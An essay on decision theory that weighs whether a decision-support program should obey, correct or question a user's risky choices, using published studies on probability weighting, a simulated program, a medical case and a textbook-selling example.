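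### One simulation, two yardsticks

The economist Glenn Harrison proposes to judge people's decisions by their own attitudes to risk. In 2016 he and Jia Min Ng estimated a model of risky choice for each participant from choices between gambles, then used it to judge the same person's decisions about insurance. They judged participants by expected utility if their choices fit it, and by rank-dependent utility if they weighted probabilities. An insurance decision can still be a mistake under this approach, because the model is estimated from other choices.

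By this standard the student is right to sell, since 0.60 is more than 0.53. The difference could affect many people, because rank-dependent utility best described most of Harrison and Swarthout's participants. But if someone consistently makes a mistake, such as being insensitive to probability, it will end up in their model and become part of the standard.

Hines's work with Larson shows how much it matters which measure is used to evaluate the program's decisions. In their 2010 simulation, the program chose between a 95% chance of an intermediate amount and an 85% chance of 3,500. Hines and Larson write that they evaluated its decisions with the user's own utility and weighting functions. Hines's 2011 thesis instead measures errors by expected utility. The table shows the 2010 results recalculated both ways, assuming minimax regret is zero when the questions end.

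| Excess over the guaranteed limit | Published | By expected utility | By the user's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 68% | 80% |
| Up to 0.1 | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 8.5% | 9% | 0% |
| More than 0.15 | 4% | 4% | 0% |

The published figures match expected utility, so Hines and Larson seem to have used the same measure as the thesis, even though their description suggests otherwise. With the user's own weights, the guarantee fails in a fifth of the cases instead of nearly a third, and always by less than 0.1.

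Which program is best also depends on the standard used to judge the programs' decisions. The next table gives the share of cases in which each program picks the worse decision, with its largest loss in brackets.

| Program | By expected utility | By the user's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the user maximises expected utility | 32% (0.17) | 20% (0.08) |
| Knows the underlying utilities and maximises expected utility | 0% | 12% (0.05) |
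| Knows utilities and weights and follows prospect theory | 12% (0.06) | 0% |

Here, correcting the utilities is an improvement both by expected utility and by the person's own weights. In the bookstore, it is an improvement only by expected utility. Selling is 0.1 worse than consigning by that measure, but consigning is 0.07 worse than selling by the student's own weights. The two cases differ because the bookstore's offer is itself a standard gamble, so a program that makes no correction repeats the student's own choice.

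A designer therefore has to decide what the program should maximise before choosing the questions it asks. Hines and Larson's outcome queries are enough for a program that maximises expected utility, but one that follows Harrison has to measure the person's probability weights too.

### A patient who cannot answer

Li, Li and Wakker (2013), in *If nudge cannot be applied*, defend correction with the case of a temporarily unconscious patient who has impaired vision. An immediate operation has a 90% chance of restoring perfect vision and a 10% chance of causing blindness. The doctor has to decide now whether to operate, and can't avoid taking a position because doing nothing is also a decision.

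The doctor's only guide is earlier survey answers about living with impaired vision. Some are probability equivalents and others are certainty equivalents, which should lead to the same figure. Li and colleagues vary what the doctor knows:

| What the doctor knows | Strict anti-paternalist | Weak paternalist | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 similar patients gave probability equivalents averaging 0.91 | Don't operate | Operate | Operate |
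| As above, but their certainty equivalents imply 0.85 | Operate | Operate | Operate |
| As above, and this patient's own probability equivalent was 0.91 | Don't operate | Operate | Operate |
| Only that this patient's own probability equivalent was 0.91 | Don't operate | Don't operate | Operate |

In the second case, nearly everyone should agree to operate. If 0.91 is right, operating is worse by only 0.01, but if 0.85 is right, doing nothing is worse by 0.05. Li and colleagues extend this conclusion to the last case because research has repeatedly found that probability equivalents are too high. They compare a doctor who trusts the 0.91 because this patient never contradicted it to one who declares a disease absent without testing for it.

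They are right that the doctor cannot stay neutral. Their argument does not assume expected utility, only transitivity and the rule that a higher chance of the better outcome is better, but this also limits what they have shown. The standard correction for probability weighting and loss aversion lowers 0.91 to 0.67, and the certainty-equivalent figure from 0.85 to 0.65. The two methods now nearly agree, and a doctor who relied on the corrected figures would operate with a 30% risk of blindness, although by their uncorrected answers to either method these patients would refuse any risk above 15%. The inconsistency in the answers justifies going from 0.91 to 0.85. Going from 0.85 to two thirds also requires removing the probability weights, which the doctor can justify only by accepting expected utility as a norm.

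### Obey, correct or ask

The student, unlike the patient, can answer. The table gives the student's loss by the standard they would accept after seeing the arithmetic.

| Policy | A student who would change their mind | A student who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Obey: sell the book | 0.10 | 0 |
| Correct: consign it | 0 | 0.07 |
| Show the conflict and ask | One more question | One more question |

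If the two kinds of loss are comparable, which is debatable, correcting without asking is better than obeying when more than about 40% of students would change their minds. Some students probably would, and others would not. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which many people wanted to follow rules such as independence and revised choices that broke them, but others did not.

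A program that asks the student doesn't need such an estimate, and Bleichrodt and colleagues treat the correction as a fallback for when asking is impossible. After ten or twenty questions, the program can easily ask one more, so there is little reason to correct the student's answers without asking.

The way the program asks the student can influence the answer. "Consigning brings in $26 more on average" and "three times in ten you will get nothing" are both true, but the first favours consigning and the second favours selling. The program should show both statements without marking either choice as correct. If the student still wants to sell, it should sell. Sugden suggests treating the person as the principal and the decision-maker as their agent, and people who know that their choices depend on context may still want an agent to respect those choices.

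A program that runs household appliances cannot ask about every wash. But when small decisions recur often and are judged together, maximising with or without probability weighting mostly leads to the same choices. Suppose the student has a hundred such textbooks, each with an independent 70% chance of selling. If the student judges each book separately, probability weighting favours selling them all to the store, for a total of $3,000. Consigning them all brings in $5,600 on average, and the chance of ending up with less than $3,000 is below one in a billion. A student who saw these totals would consign every book, with or without probability weighting. The program can therefore maximise expected utility for the dishwasher and ask only about the operation.
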